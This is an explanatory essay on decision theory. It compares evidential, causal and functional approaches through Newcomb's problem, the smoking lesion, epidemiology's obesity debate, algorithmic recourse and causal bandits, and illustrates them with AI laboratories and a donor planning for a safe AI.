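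For this laboratory, conditioning and intervening give the same result. It already knows it is cautious, so choosing an oracle can't be further evidence of that. Pearl's general rule is that once the values of all the action's parents are known, the other probabilities are the same whether the action came about naturally or by intervention.

This is the idea behind the "tickle" defence of evidential decision theory, the view that an agent should judge options by the outcomes they are evidence for. The usual objection to that view is the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary case in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. A person who conditions on smoking will treat it as a sign of the lesion and give it up, although quitting won't improve their health. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the person's chance of cancer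 at 99 per cent with the lesion and 1 per cent without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to them, and avoiding death from cancer $1,000,000. With these figures, somebody who conditions will refuse to smoke if smokers are even about a tenth of a percentage point more likely than non-smokers to have the lesion.

The defence is that the lesion can affect the choice only by making the person want to smoke, and the person can feel that desire (the tickle) before deciding. Once they notice the desire, they already have the evidence that they may have the lesion. Smoking adds no further evidence, so they may as well smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the defence to Ellery Eells, and accept that it gives a version of evidential decision theory under which the person smokes.

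It depends on accurate self-knowledge. Suppose a laboratory is 90 per cent sure that it is cautious. Intervening gives 0.66 for an oracle and 0.56 for an agent AI, which is still a difference of 0.10. Conditioning gives about 0.69 and 0.48, because choosing an agent AI would lower the laboratory's confidence that it is cautious from 90 to 69 per cent. Conditioning therefore still makes the benefit of an oracle look about twice as large as it is. An organisation is also more likely than a person to be wrong about what drives its decisions. Its directors may think they are cautious when the choice depends on what their investors want.

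### Dawid's formulation

Dawid compares actions without giving the agent's own choice a probability. He treats the action as a variable whose value the agent sets, so it isn't random in the way the outcome is. For each available action a, there is one distribution, Pₐ, over what would follow if the agent took it. He calls these distributions hypothetical. The agent ranks them by whatever features matter to it and takes the action with the highest-ranked distribution.

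His example is a person with a headache deciding whether to take two aspirins. One distribution describes how long the headache would last with the aspirins, and the other how long it would last without them. If the averages were 30 and 50 minutes (invented figures), a person who wanted the shortest headache on average would take the aspirins. A person who mainly feared a headache lasting all day would compare the probability of that under each distribution. Neither needs to know how likely they are to take the aspirins.

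Conditioning on an action a requires P(a) to be nonzero, because P(outcome | a) has P(a) in its denominator. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this makes an evidential agent's choices depend on what it expects itself to do. If it is certain that it won't take an option, it can't evaluate that option, so it will do what it expected to do, however bad that is.

In the laboratory example, the directors need only 0.50 and 0.40, or 0.7 and 0.6 if they know that they are cautious. The 0.8 describes how other cautious laboratories behave. It helps in interpreting the record, but the directors don't have to ask whether they themselves are 80 per cent likely to choose an oracle.

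The hypothetical distributions are hard to find because most of the evidence comes from other people's choices. Suppose evening headaches last longer than morning ones, and people mostly take aspirin in the evening. People who took aspirin could then have longer recorded headaches than people who didn't, even if aspirin shortens every headache it is taken for. Dawid deals with this by separating the treatment somebody was going to have from the treatment they actually get. Being about to take aspirin is a sign of an evening headache, even if somebody takes the tablets away at the last moment.

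A laboratory that intends to build an oracle is likewise probably cautious, and would probably run a safer agent AI project than most if it had to. But everyone in an ordinary record did what they intended, so we can't tell from the record whether intentions carry such information. According to Dawid, the most convincing reason to rule out that they do is knowing that a randomising device assigned the treatments.

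He also denies that there is an objective distribution for the agent to discover. The person with the headache could learn from other people's headaches or from their own past ones. The two sources might give different answers, and their own headaches are arguably more relevant.

### Newcomb's problem

In the cases so far, an evidential theorist can usually explain away the disagreement by saying that the agent should take account of what it knows about itself. This is harder in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only an opaque box, B, or both B and a transparent box, A, which contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already prepared B and left. She put $1,000,000 in it if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and nothing if she predicted both.

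Treating dollars as utility, and the predictor as equally accurate about both choices, conditioning gives

take only B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only B, and it would do so with any predictor that is more than 50.05 per cent accurate.

Causal decision theory judges options by what they would cause, and the choice can't cause money to appear in a box that somebody filled earlier. In the causal graph, the agent's predisposition affects both the choice and the prediction. Intervening on the choice removes the arrow from the predisposition, so B has the same chance of being full whichever option the agent takes. Writing p for this chance gives

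take only B: p × $1,000,000

take both: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is $1,000 better for every value of p. Dawid's formulation seems to lead to the same choice. He thinks it is usually reasonable to treat anything settled before the decision as having the same distribution under every action, and the contents of B are already settled.

### The case for each side

Causal theorists can ask what a friend who could see inside box B would want the agent to do. The friend would want the agent to take both boxes whether B is full or empty, since the agent would get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is full and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. The agent knows this without hearing from the friend, so it seems odd to take only B.

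Yudkowsky and Soares give another example that favours the causal side. An agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If you learned that she had picked up the $1, you might infer that she had a good reason, perhaps that a man nearby was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she picks up the $1 because of that inference, there is no such man, and she ends up with $99 less than if she had picked up the $100.

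The evidential side replies that people who take only B nearly always end up with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always end up with a thousand. Causal theorists expect this result too. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosopher James Joyce answers that the predictor rewards irrationality. In his view, the predictor has already given the rational agent a worse set of boxes, and the agent can't be faulted for getting the most out of them.

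This answer works less well when the agent can refuse to take part. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer devised a case in which a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. At least one box must contain $3, so the causal buyer always thinks that one of them has at least an even chance of containing the money. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so he buys it. But whichever box he buys is empty three times in four, so on average he pays $1 and gets back 75 cents. He could have refused, so he can't blame the loss on having only bad options.

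Evidential decision theory also has a problem case, the smoking lesion. The tickle defence helps there, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that it can also lead an evidential agent to take both of Newcomb's boxes. If the predictor relies on inclinations that the agent can detect in herself before choosing, her choice gives her no new evidence about what is in B. She would still have a reason to take only B if the predictor could anticipate all of her thinking, including any last-minute change of mind. An evidential theorist who wants to smoke and also take only B has to explain why self-knowledge removes the evidence in the smoking lesion but not in Newcomb's problem.

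### Whether a choice is an intervention

One attempt to defuse the dispute starts from the fact that intervening can be written as a kind of conditioning. Pearl does this by adding a variable to the graph with an arrow into the action. This variable is normally "idle", but can take a value such as do(oracle), which overrides the action's usual causes. Conditioning on that value gives the intervention probabilities. Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* likewise holds that the probabilities after an intervention can be considered certain conditional probabilities.

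Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of the debate between the two camps is therefore misplaced. The camps disagree about which event to condition on. If the laboratory conditions on the event that it builds an oracle, its chance of safety is 0.62, given the figures above. If it conditions instead on an action that brings this event about, treated as an outside intervention, the chance is 0.50.

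But an ordinary decision isn't obviously an outside intervention. A cautious laboratory chooses an oracle partly because it is cautious, so the arrow that the formula removes is real. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* extends Glymour and Meek's proposal. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, finds three problems with the proposal and thinks that fixing them leads back to roughly the theories that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms published in the early 1980s.

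Lewis's version doesn't require the choice to be uncaused. The agent lists the ways in which outcomes might depend on its actions, and gives each one its present probability. The laboratory has two possibilities to consider:

- It is cautious, so an oracle would be safe with probability 0.7 and an agent AI with probability 0.6.
- It isn't cautious, so the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2.

It averages over the two without letting the option under consideration change how likely each one is. If each has a probability of a half, the results are again 0.50 and 0.40. The sum is the same as in the adjustment formula, but the reason for it is different. The laboratory ignores the link from its caution to its choice because choosing an oracle wouldn't make it more cautious, even though its caution may well lead it to choose one.

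### Intervening on the decision procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a later name for the Singularity Institute), think that both theories are wrong. They want an agent to take only B in Newcomb's problem and also to smoke in the lesion problem, which other philosophers had argued was inconsistent. Their functional decision theory uses an intervention, but on a different variable:

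Evidential: Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

Causal: Σ P(outcome | do(a)) × U(outcome)

Functional: Σ P(outcome | do(my decision procedure outputs a)) × U(outcome)

The agent thinks of its decision procedure as a mathematical function from beliefs and goals to an action, and asks what would follow if that function gave a different output. The output affects what the agent's body does and anything else that depends on the same function, wherever and whenever it is. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too.

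In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure. If the procedure outputs "take only B", the predictor's model very probably did too, and B is probably full. The functional calculation gives $990,000 for taking only B and $11,000 for taking both, the same as conditioning. The lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so changing the procedure's output does not change the chance of cancer, and the functional agent smokes.

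One argument for treating the cases differently is that a causal agent, if offered two binding promises in advance, would see a reason to make only one of them. She would commit to taking only box B before the predictor made a prediction, because the commitment would cause the box to be full. She would see no point in committing not to smoke. A functional agent acts as though it had already made the useful promises, so it doesn't have to foresee each problem.

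In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will rescue her only if she will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. The driver can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. A causal agent wouldn't pay once she reached the city, because she would gain nothing by it. An evidential agent wouldn't pay either, because she would already know she was safe. The driver sees that neither can honestly promise the money and leaves them behind. A functional agent would pay, so the driver rescues her.

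Functional decision theory requires an agent to ask what would follow if a function gave a different output from the one it does give, which is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, which is a serious technical gap in the theory. They assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on its decision procedure, and describe finding a way to construct one as perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

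A causal theorist can also reject the standard that defenders of functional decision theory use, which is how much a theory's followers earn on average across the dilemmas. Higher average earnings are a good reason to want to be a functional agent before you meet the predictor or the driver, but they aren't clearly a reason to give the driver $1,000 once you are safely in the city and nothing further depends on it.

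### When the theories agree

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, all three theories give the same answer if everything that correlates with the action does so because the action causes it. The action can also correlate with the agent's decision procedure, provided nothing else depends on that procedure. For example, carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, and nobody makes it rain based on a prediction of whether you will carry one. If you have already seen the forecast that makes you take the umbrella, taking it gives you no further evidence about the weather.

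A laboratory can often reach this position by listing the things that might affect both its choice and the outcome, finding out how each applies to it, and taking that into account when it compares its options. The laboratory that knew it was cautious arrived at 0.7 and 0.6 in this way, and all three theories give those figures. The theories disagree again if some common cause is still hidden from the laboratory, or if somebody else's behaviour depends on how the laboratory reasons.

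### Laboratories that think alike

Such a dependence is most likely to come from other laboratories. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, in which two agents who reason the same way choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Lewis showed that this has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the contents of box B. Causal agents both defect, because defecting earns each of them an extra $1,000 whatever the other does, whereas evidential and functional agents cooperate.

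Now suppose two rival laboratories choose in the same week without communicating. Each would gain by building an agent AI, but both would be better off with two oracles than with two agent AIs. These are one laboratory's invented utilities:

| | Rival builds an oracle | Rival builds an agent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Build an oracle | 8 | 2 |
| Build an agent AI | 10 | 4 |

Building an agent AI is better by 2 whatever the rival does, so causal decision theory recommends it. But suppose that the laboratories are similar enough to make the same choice 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice it is. Conditioning then gives

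build an oracle: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4

build an agent AI: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6

Evidential decision theory recommends the oracle. It would do so for any chance of matching above two in three.

Functional decision theory's recommendation depends on why the choices match. If both laboratories reason through the same considerations in the same way, they are like two calculators doing the same sum, and the functional answer is also 7.4 against 4.6. But if both recruited from the same university department, their staff may have picked up a liking for oracles there that sways the choice without anybody noticing. This case is more like the lesion. The rival's choice doesn't depend on how this laboratory reasons, so functional decision theory gives the same answer as the causal theory and recommends the agent AI.

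| Why the choices match | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory's choice influences the other's | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Both laboratories follow the same reasoning | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts |
| A hidden common cause sways both | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The top row covers ordinary influence, such as an announcement that persuades the rival to follow, and no theory has difficulty with it. The other rows apply only to the match between the two laboratories' choices that remains after this laboratory has considered what it already knows. Both laboratories may choose oracles because they have read the same alarming test results. Once this laboratory has read them, it can already predict that its rival will be alarmed, and its own choice adds little to that prediction. The way it weighs the results against the commercial pressure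 could still add something, if its rival weighs them in the same way.

Rival companies have different owners, finances and board members, so a 90 per cent match after allowing for all their shared information would be surprising. It would be less surprising between two copies of the same computer program. A laboratory that can't decide which theory is right can first estimate how strong the remaining match is. If the match is below two in three, all three theories recommend the agent AI in this example.

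## Replacing a desired result with actions that might bring it about

Nobody can complete a friendly AI (FAI) just by deciding to, and it is also unclear what do(complete FAI) would mean. An FAI could come from ten years of careful work, a hurried effort by a team afraid of being overtaken, or a government that took over a half-finished design. These routes could produce different machines, and each would also affect the world in other ways. Someone can write P(good future | do(complete FAI)) without specifying which route they mean.

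Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have argued about the same problem for years. Their usual example is body weight.

### Does obesity shorten life?

Many observational studies, which record how people live without intervening, have found a strong link between obesity and early death and presented it as causal. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argued that the causal question in these studies is unclear. The studies compare people with different body mass indexes (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) but don't specify what would change a person's BMI. Different methods of changing it could give the same person the same BMI but different risks of death.

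Exercise and liposuction both make people lighter, but an observational study doesn't show how anyone in it came to have a BMI of 20. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes Hernán and Taubman, who therefore called the outcome somebody would have if assigned to a BMI of 20 "too vague a concept". They argue that the studies violate "consistency", the condition that a person's actual outcome at a given BMI is the same as the outcome they would have had if somebody had assigned them that BMI. Consistency fails for a man who has a BMI of 20 because he is ill, if exercise would have given him the same BMI and a longer life.

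Healthcare Economist's *john dinardo hates freakonomics* (2008) reports a similar point that the economist John DiNardo made in 2007 about the diet drug Redux. He wrote that the consensus seemed to be that the drug's side effects, not the reduction in obesity, had caused heart problems. He thought discussing the effect of Redux or of exercise was more intelligible, and more relevant to policy, than discussing the "effect" of obesity.

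A doctor choosing a treatment therefore needs to know what the drug or the exercise would do. The doctor can't rely on the difference in lifespan between heavy and light people, even if researchers have adjusted it perfectly for confounders.

### Pearl's reply

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, agrees that the risk of death depends on how people lose weight, but denies that this makes do(obesity) undefined. He defines it as an imaginary, minimal intervention that sets a person's obesity and changes nothing else except what obesity affects. He pictures Lady Nature increasing the fat in a particular muscle by 1 per cent without touching the person's diet or exercise.

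He compares obesity to the pressure of a gas, which people can change only by changing its volume, temperature or amount. Each of those changes has its own side effects, but it still makes sense to say that tyre pressure affects how bumpy a road feels. Doctors likewise measure blood pressure and discuss its effects, although the ways of changing it differ.

*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* raises the related objection that, on Hernán and Taubman's view, neither high blood pressure nor carrying a BRCA1 mutation could count as a cause, although epidemiologists have long studied such states successfully. Pearce and Vandenbroucke, in *Educational note*, count both states and events, including actions, as causes. An agent can agree that obesity is a cause and still leave "be less obese" off its list of options, because that isn't an action.

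Knowing the effect of a state, such as smoking or obesity, is still useful for ruling actions out. In Pearl's example, no available law or school programme can stop people smoking, but a government can restrict cigarette advertising. Researchers want to know the effect of smoking itself because it is a stable biological fact that holds even in countries where people respond differently to advertisements. If smoking had no effect on cancer, cigarette taxes and anti-smoking lessons wouldn't reduce cancer either, so a single finding would rule out many policies for reducing cancer. Similarly, Pearl says that if obesity had no effect on anything you cared about, you should turn away a salesman with a new drug for it, however well the drug reduced obesity.

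The salesman argument assumes that weight loss is the drug's only effect. In general, a treatment can have effects through weight and in other ways. Suppose, using invented figures, that these two parts add together. Losing 10 kilograms adds 2 years of life by itself, and smaller losses add proportionally less. A drug reduces weight by 10 kilograms, but its side effects shorten life by 3 years. An exercise programme reduces weight by only 4 kilograms but adds 1.5 years by strengthening the heart.

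drug: 2 − 3 = −1 year

exercise: 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3 years

Someone who ranked the treatments by weight loss would choose the drug and lose a year of life, which is what Hernán and Taubman worry about. If weight turned out to have no effect on lifespan, the drug would lose its only benefit, as Pearl says, but the exercise would still add 1.5 years of life.

Nesov reasoned in the same way when he doubted the value of completing an oracle that might be unsafe. If the likely outcomes under P(outcome | do(complete oracle)) are bad enough, the agent has a strong reason not to fund an oracle team, unless the team's work would be valuable apart from the finished oracle.

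### Results that come in several versions

Pearl's minimal intervention deals with side effects, but the agent still has to specify exactly what the intervention sets. Pearl accepts that BMI is only a coarse stand-in for obesity, which he would ideally describe with many factors. He also says that partly specified actions, such as "paint the wall red or blue", have a range of effects instead of a single one.

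Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through a case of this kind. In their hypothetical example, researchers measure total cholesterol without knowing that it combines two substances. One of them, LDL, causes heart disease and the other, HDL, prevents it:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
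| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Two of the rows have medium total cholesterol, so a treatment that brings a patient's total to "medium" could leave the patient with a 0.1 or a 0.8 chance of heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines assume that 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently of each other, which makes the population's overall chance about 0.48. The treatment might cut the risk to about a fifth of that figure or raise it by two thirds.

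In the records, about 61 per cent of people who already have medium cholesterol have heart disease. This is an average over two kinds of people, and most of the group has high LDL. A particular drug might not produce the same mixture, so we can't rely on this figure to predict the drug's effect on heart disease.

A randomised trial could also mislead. If the trial drug raised HDL, the trial would show that medium cholesterol is safe, and a doctor whose own drug raised LDL couldn't tell from the results that it might be harmful. Spirtes and Scheines think the most informative answer to "What does setting cholesterol to medium do?" is to give both possible values, 0.1 and 0.8. Giving only one would be misleading. A researcher could also assign a probability to each underlying combination, or answer "can't tell".

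Someone choosing a treatment can avoid the question by comparing specific drugs and diets and finding out what each does to HDL and LDL. This much detail isn't always necessary. In a second version of the example, the chance of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and is 0.3 at "medium" whether HDL or LDL is high. "Set total cholesterol to medium" is then precise enough for a patient who cares only about heart disease, but too vague for one who also fears a second disease, which affects 90 per cent of people with high HDL and 20 per cent of those with low HDL.

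"Complete a friendly AI" is probably too vague in the same way, because two machines could both meet a stated design and still behave differently in situations the designers didn't foresee. Suppose, with invented figures, that a carefully built machine has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and a hurried one has a 40 per cent chance. A donor could pay one team's salaries for ten years, which gives a 10 per cent chance of a careful completion, or offer a prize for the first completed design, which gives a 20 per cent chance of a hurried one. The prize is twice as likely to lead to completion, but it gives an 8 per cent chance of a safe machine, compared with 9 per cent for the salaries. It also gives a 12 per cent chance of an unsafe machine, compared with 1 per cent for the salaries.

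### Assigning a treatment and taking it

Since patients don't always take what a doctor prescribes, medical researchers distinguish the effect of assigning a treatment from the effect of taking it.

In this invented example, drug A raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points in patients who take it, and drug B raises it by 15. Drug A makes people feel sick, so only half of patients take it when a doctor prescribes it, while 90 per cent take drug B. A prescription has no effect on patients who don't take the drug.

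assign A: 0.5 × 20 = 10 points

assign B: 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 points

The doctor should prescribe B. Comparing 20 with 15 would repeat the mistake in Pollock's bus strike, because it treats something that might not happen as part of the action. But a patient who is sure to take whichever drug is in the cupboard should ask for A. The doctor and the patient agree about both drugs, but the patient can choose to take A, whereas the doctor can only prescribe it.

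Drug A would be the better prescription if more than 67.5 per cent of patients took it. The doctor might achieve this by also prescribing a remedy for the sickness. If 75 per cent of patients then took A, prescribing it with the remedy would be worth 15 points, more than either original option. Once the agent has separated the action from the result, it can see which step between them is least likely to happen and look for an action that makes that step more likely.

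The 20 and the 15 have to be the effects on patients who would take the drugs, and these are hard to measure. Comparing patients who took a drug with those who didn't is unreliable, as a trial of a pill with no active ingredient shows. Suppose 1,000 patients get this dummy pill (the figures are again invented). Of the 600 who take it regularly, 60 (10 per cent) die within five years. Of the 400 who don't, 80 (20 per cent) die.

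Taking the pill seemed to halve the risk of death, but no chemical effect could explain this. Perhaps the patients who took it also followed their doctors' other advice more carefully, or perhaps the sickest patients stopped taking it. In either case, patients who took the pill regularly were already likely to live longer.

Suppose that another 1,000 patients, chosen at random from the same population, get a real drug, and that the same number take it and the same number die as in the first group. The overall death rate is 14 per cent in both groups, so the trial gives no evidence that the drug works. But a researcher who only compared patients in the second group who took the drug with those who didn't would conclude that it halves mortality.

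Comparing people who took A with people who took B has the same flaw. If A is unpleasant, only the hardiest patients may keep taking it, which will make A look better than it is. If treatments were assigned at random, the reliable comparison is between everyone assigned to A and everyone assigned to B, including people who never took their treatment. Since the doctor's action is to assign a treatment, this comparison also answers the doctor's question directly.

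A funder can make this mistake by judging a safety research programme only by the laboratories that completed it. Those laboratories had enough money and patience to finish, and they might have done well without the programme. To find out what offering the programme does, the funder also has to include the laboratories that accepted the offer and then dropped out.

### Advice that names a target

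Advice to a loan applicant can also name a result where it should name an action. Algorithmic recourse is the study of what people can do to reverse an unfavourable decision by an automated system. A common approach finds the smallest change in the applicant's details that would have led to approval, and presents the changed details as a target. This tells applicants which details need to change, but not what they could do to change them.

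Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that such advice can ask for too much. In their example, a lender approves a loan if

salary + 5 × bank balance

reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000, and the lender refuses. The usual approach would tell the applicant to raise the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000. But people in this example who want to buy a home save 30 per cent of what they earn. A raise of $10,000 would therefore add $3,000 to the balance as well:

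$85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000

The advice to earn $100,000 overstates the raise the applicant needs by a factor of two and a half, because it leaves out the effect of salary on savings. Karimi and colleagues measure the effort a change takes by its size relative to the range of values the variable takes. On this measure, adding $5,000 to the balance takes about twice as much effort as getting the $10,000 raise. An applicant who can get money from relatives more easily than a raise from an employer might reasonably disagree.

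Following the advice can also fail to change the decision. In a second example, a farming team wants a better yield from its rice paddy and can mainly choose the location. A system that treats every factor separately might advise moving to higher ground. But if each extra 100 metres of height lowers the temperature by 1°C, the predicted yield may not improve.

Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing only the variables named in the target is guaranteed to work only if those variables don't affect any of the others. Applicants could try to hold the other variables fixed, but that takes effort too. The paper's method searches over interventions, works out what each would change further down the causal graph, and picks the one that gets approval with the least effort. If the graph and its equations are correct, this never takes more effort than following the target-based advice.

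The researchers also tried the method on a German data set of credit customers. One 32-year-old man, whom the model had classed as risky, wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The target-based method advised him to be 38. The causal method advised him to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. This took 42 per cent less effort on the paper's measure. Across 50 refused customers, the target-based advice required on average 39 per cent more effort than the causal advice with one type of prediction model and 65 per cent more with another. These reductions in effort depend on equations that the researchers fitted to the data and on there being no hidden common causes, and no customer followed the advice.

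Even the better advice doesn't quite name an action, because most people can't get a $10,000 raise by deciding to. They can ask their employer for one or apply for other jobs, and either attempt can fail. As Karimi and colleagues mention, a new job would also change how long the applicant has been with their employer, which the lender may also consider.

The paper sorts variables into three groups: those nobody can change, such as an applicant's race; those that can change only through other things, as a credit score does through savings; and those the applicant can act on directly, such as a bank balance. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) is about how people differ in what they can change. Someone with no spare income may be no more able to raise their bank balance than their credit score. The completion of a friendly AI is like the credit score, since people can affect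 it only by changing other things first.

Actions also differ in whether they replace a variable's usual causes or add to them. An applicant who borrows $5,000 from relatives can keep saving from their salary, so the loan adds to the balance without fixing its total. For such cases, Karimi and colleagues give a second formula, which keeps the arrows into the variable. A donation to a research team usually adds to the team's existing income in the same way, so the donor has to consider whether it will reduce the team's income from other sources.

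### When nobody can set the most important variable

If the agent can't set the variable that matters most, it has to set one further back in the causal graph instead. In *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-manipulable Variables*, Lee and Bareinboim (2018) showed how to choose which variables to set without missing a good option or keeping useless ones. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions and learns from the rewards how good each one is. Here the actions are interventions on the variables in a causal graph.

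Their main example has three variables:

diet → cholesterol → heart failure

A hidden factor also affects both diet and heart failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of heart failure is 10 per cent with low cholesterol and 30 per cent with high cholesterol. A strict diet leads to low cholesterol in 70 per cent of people, and an ordinary diet does so in 20 per cent.

set cholesterol to low: 0.1

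order the strict diet: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16

order the ordinary diet: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26

If the agent could set cholesterol directly, it would never need to consider diets. A diet works only by changing cholesterol, so its expected result is an average of the results at different cholesterol levels, which can't be better than the result at the best level. But nobody can set cholesterol directly. If the agent just removes "set cholesterol" from its list of actions, the only one left is to do nothing, because it had already discarded the diets as inferior. Lee and Bareinboim show that the agent has to work out the list again, and that the new list includes the diets.

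Doing nothing remains an option in both cases. The hidden common cause could be something people sense about their own health that leads them to choose a suitable diet. Ordering everyone to follow the same diet would then make no use of this information.

For larger graphs, Lee and Bareinboim remove the variables that the agent can't set and redraw the arrows. If A affected B only through a removed variable, A gets an arrow straight to B. If a removed variable affected both A and B, it becomes a hidden common cause of the two. They prove that the smaller graph gives the correct list of the sets of variables that could be the best to set in some system with the original graph. In the largest of their three simulated systems, this reduced 27 possible actions to 15. Over 10,000 rounds, an algorithm choosing among the 15 lost about half as much reward through poor choices as the same algorithm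 choosing among all 27.

A variable that is off the list can still be useful in the calculation. In the diet example, the effect of an order to follow a diet is

P(failure | do(diet)) = Σ P(level | diet) × P(failure | do(level))

where the sum runs over cholesterol levels. Nobody can carry out do(level), but the agent can estimate its effect from records, by adjusting for diet. It can then work out what a diet would do without ordering anybody to follow one. This supports Pearl's view that the effect of a state is worth knowing even if nobody can set the state directly.

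The formula assumes that diet affects the heart only through the measured cholesterol level. If "cholesterol" means the total, and HDL and LDL have opposite effects, two diets could produce the same total but very different risks. The graph, the formula, and the argument for preferring to set cholesterol would then all be wrong.

Two works relax other assumptions. Lee and Bareinboim's method needs the whole graph, but observational data usually fit several graphs. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) describe a search that keeps every group of variables that could be the best to set in at least one of these graphs. They also use data from other settings to bound how good each action could be, and drop the actions that the bounds rule out. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) assumes a known graph without hidden common causes, but the agent doesn't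 know the probabilities at the start. The agent observes some of the circumstances before each choice and learns the probabilities from what happens afterwards.

The part of these methods that learns from repeated attempts doesn't apply to building a friendly AI, because nobody will get 10,000 attempts at it. The part that shortens the list of actions needs only a graph and can be useful for a single choice.

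### From a result to a list of candidates

Take a donor who wants somebody to complete a friendly AI, and who has to turn this wish into a list of options.

1. Write down what the result is for. The donor wants a future in which advanced AI is safe, and a friendly AI is one way to get it. Safe oracles are another, and so is more time before anyone builds a dangerous machine.
2. Divide the result into versions that differ in value. A carefully built machine and a hurried one should be separate entries in the graph, like HDL and LDL.
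3. Work backwards from each version. A careful completion needs a sound theory, skilled researchers and enough time. The time depends on how fast rival projects move, and their speed depends partly on money and on what their leaders believe.
4. Stop at each point where the donor can do something by deciding to, and describe the action specifically enough that different ways of doing it wouldn't change the ranking. "Improve the theory" becomes "pay these five researchers for two years".
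5. Look for the weakest step between each action and the result, and add actions that would strengthen it. If the researchers are likely to leave after a year, a longer contract may do more good than a sixth researcher.
6. Add doing nothing, and any combinations the donor can afford.
7. Follow the arrows forwards from every action, including the arrows that don't lead to the result. Published theory may help a careless rival, and a prize may make everyone hurry.
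8. Cross out an action only if another one on the list is at least as good however the uncertain facts turn out, or if its only benefit comes from a result that would be worthless.

The donor's list might then begin like this:

| Action | How it could help | What else it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pay five researchers for two years | Improves the theory behind a friendly AI | Gives rivals ideas they can use |
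| Offer a prize for the first completed design | Attracts more teams | Encourages them to hurry |
| Pay for meetings with the heads of rival projects | Persuades some of them to build oracles or slow down | Alerts others to a race |
| Keep the money for now | Leaves more to spend when the donor knows more | Lets a good team break up |

The donor found every action on the list except the last by working backward from "Complete a friendly AI", which isn't itself on the list, or from one of its alternatives. If the donor later learned that even a carefully built friendly AI would probably go wrong, the salaries would lose most of their value, but the meetings could keep theirs.

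## Allowing for later choices and for other people's

Professor Procrastinate has an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, but if he accepts he will probably keep putting it off. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described him in 1986, building on a case that Holly Smith published in 1978. Suppose, with invented values, that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining so that somebody less suitable writes it is worth 5, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. If the chance that he would write it is 0.2, then

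accept: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2

decline: 5

This case resembles the bus strike, except that nothing outside Procrastinate would stop him. He can accept by deciding to, and when the time comes he can write the review in the same way. So "accept and write the review" may seem to belong on his list, with a value of 10.

Philosophers disagree about this, and they mostly treat it as a question about moral obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the two main positions. Possibilists hold that you ought to do something if it belongs to the best series of acts you could perform over the rest of your life. Procrastinate could accept and then write, so they think he ought to accept. Actualists compare what would happen after each act, including what you would freely do later, so they think he ought to decline.

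Both sides usually assume that there is a fact about what he would do. *Probabilism* offers a solution to the debate for people who think that free choices require an open future. Its solution suits the version in which he has a 0.2 chance of writing.

### Objections to both sides

The main objection to possibilism is that somebody who acts on it can bring about the worst outcome. Procrastinate accepts because he could write the review, then doesn't write it, and the book goes without one. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline, given that he isn't going to write. This may be a fair account of what he can be blamed for, but if he expects not to write the review, the conditional obligation is the one he needs when deciding how to answer the letter.

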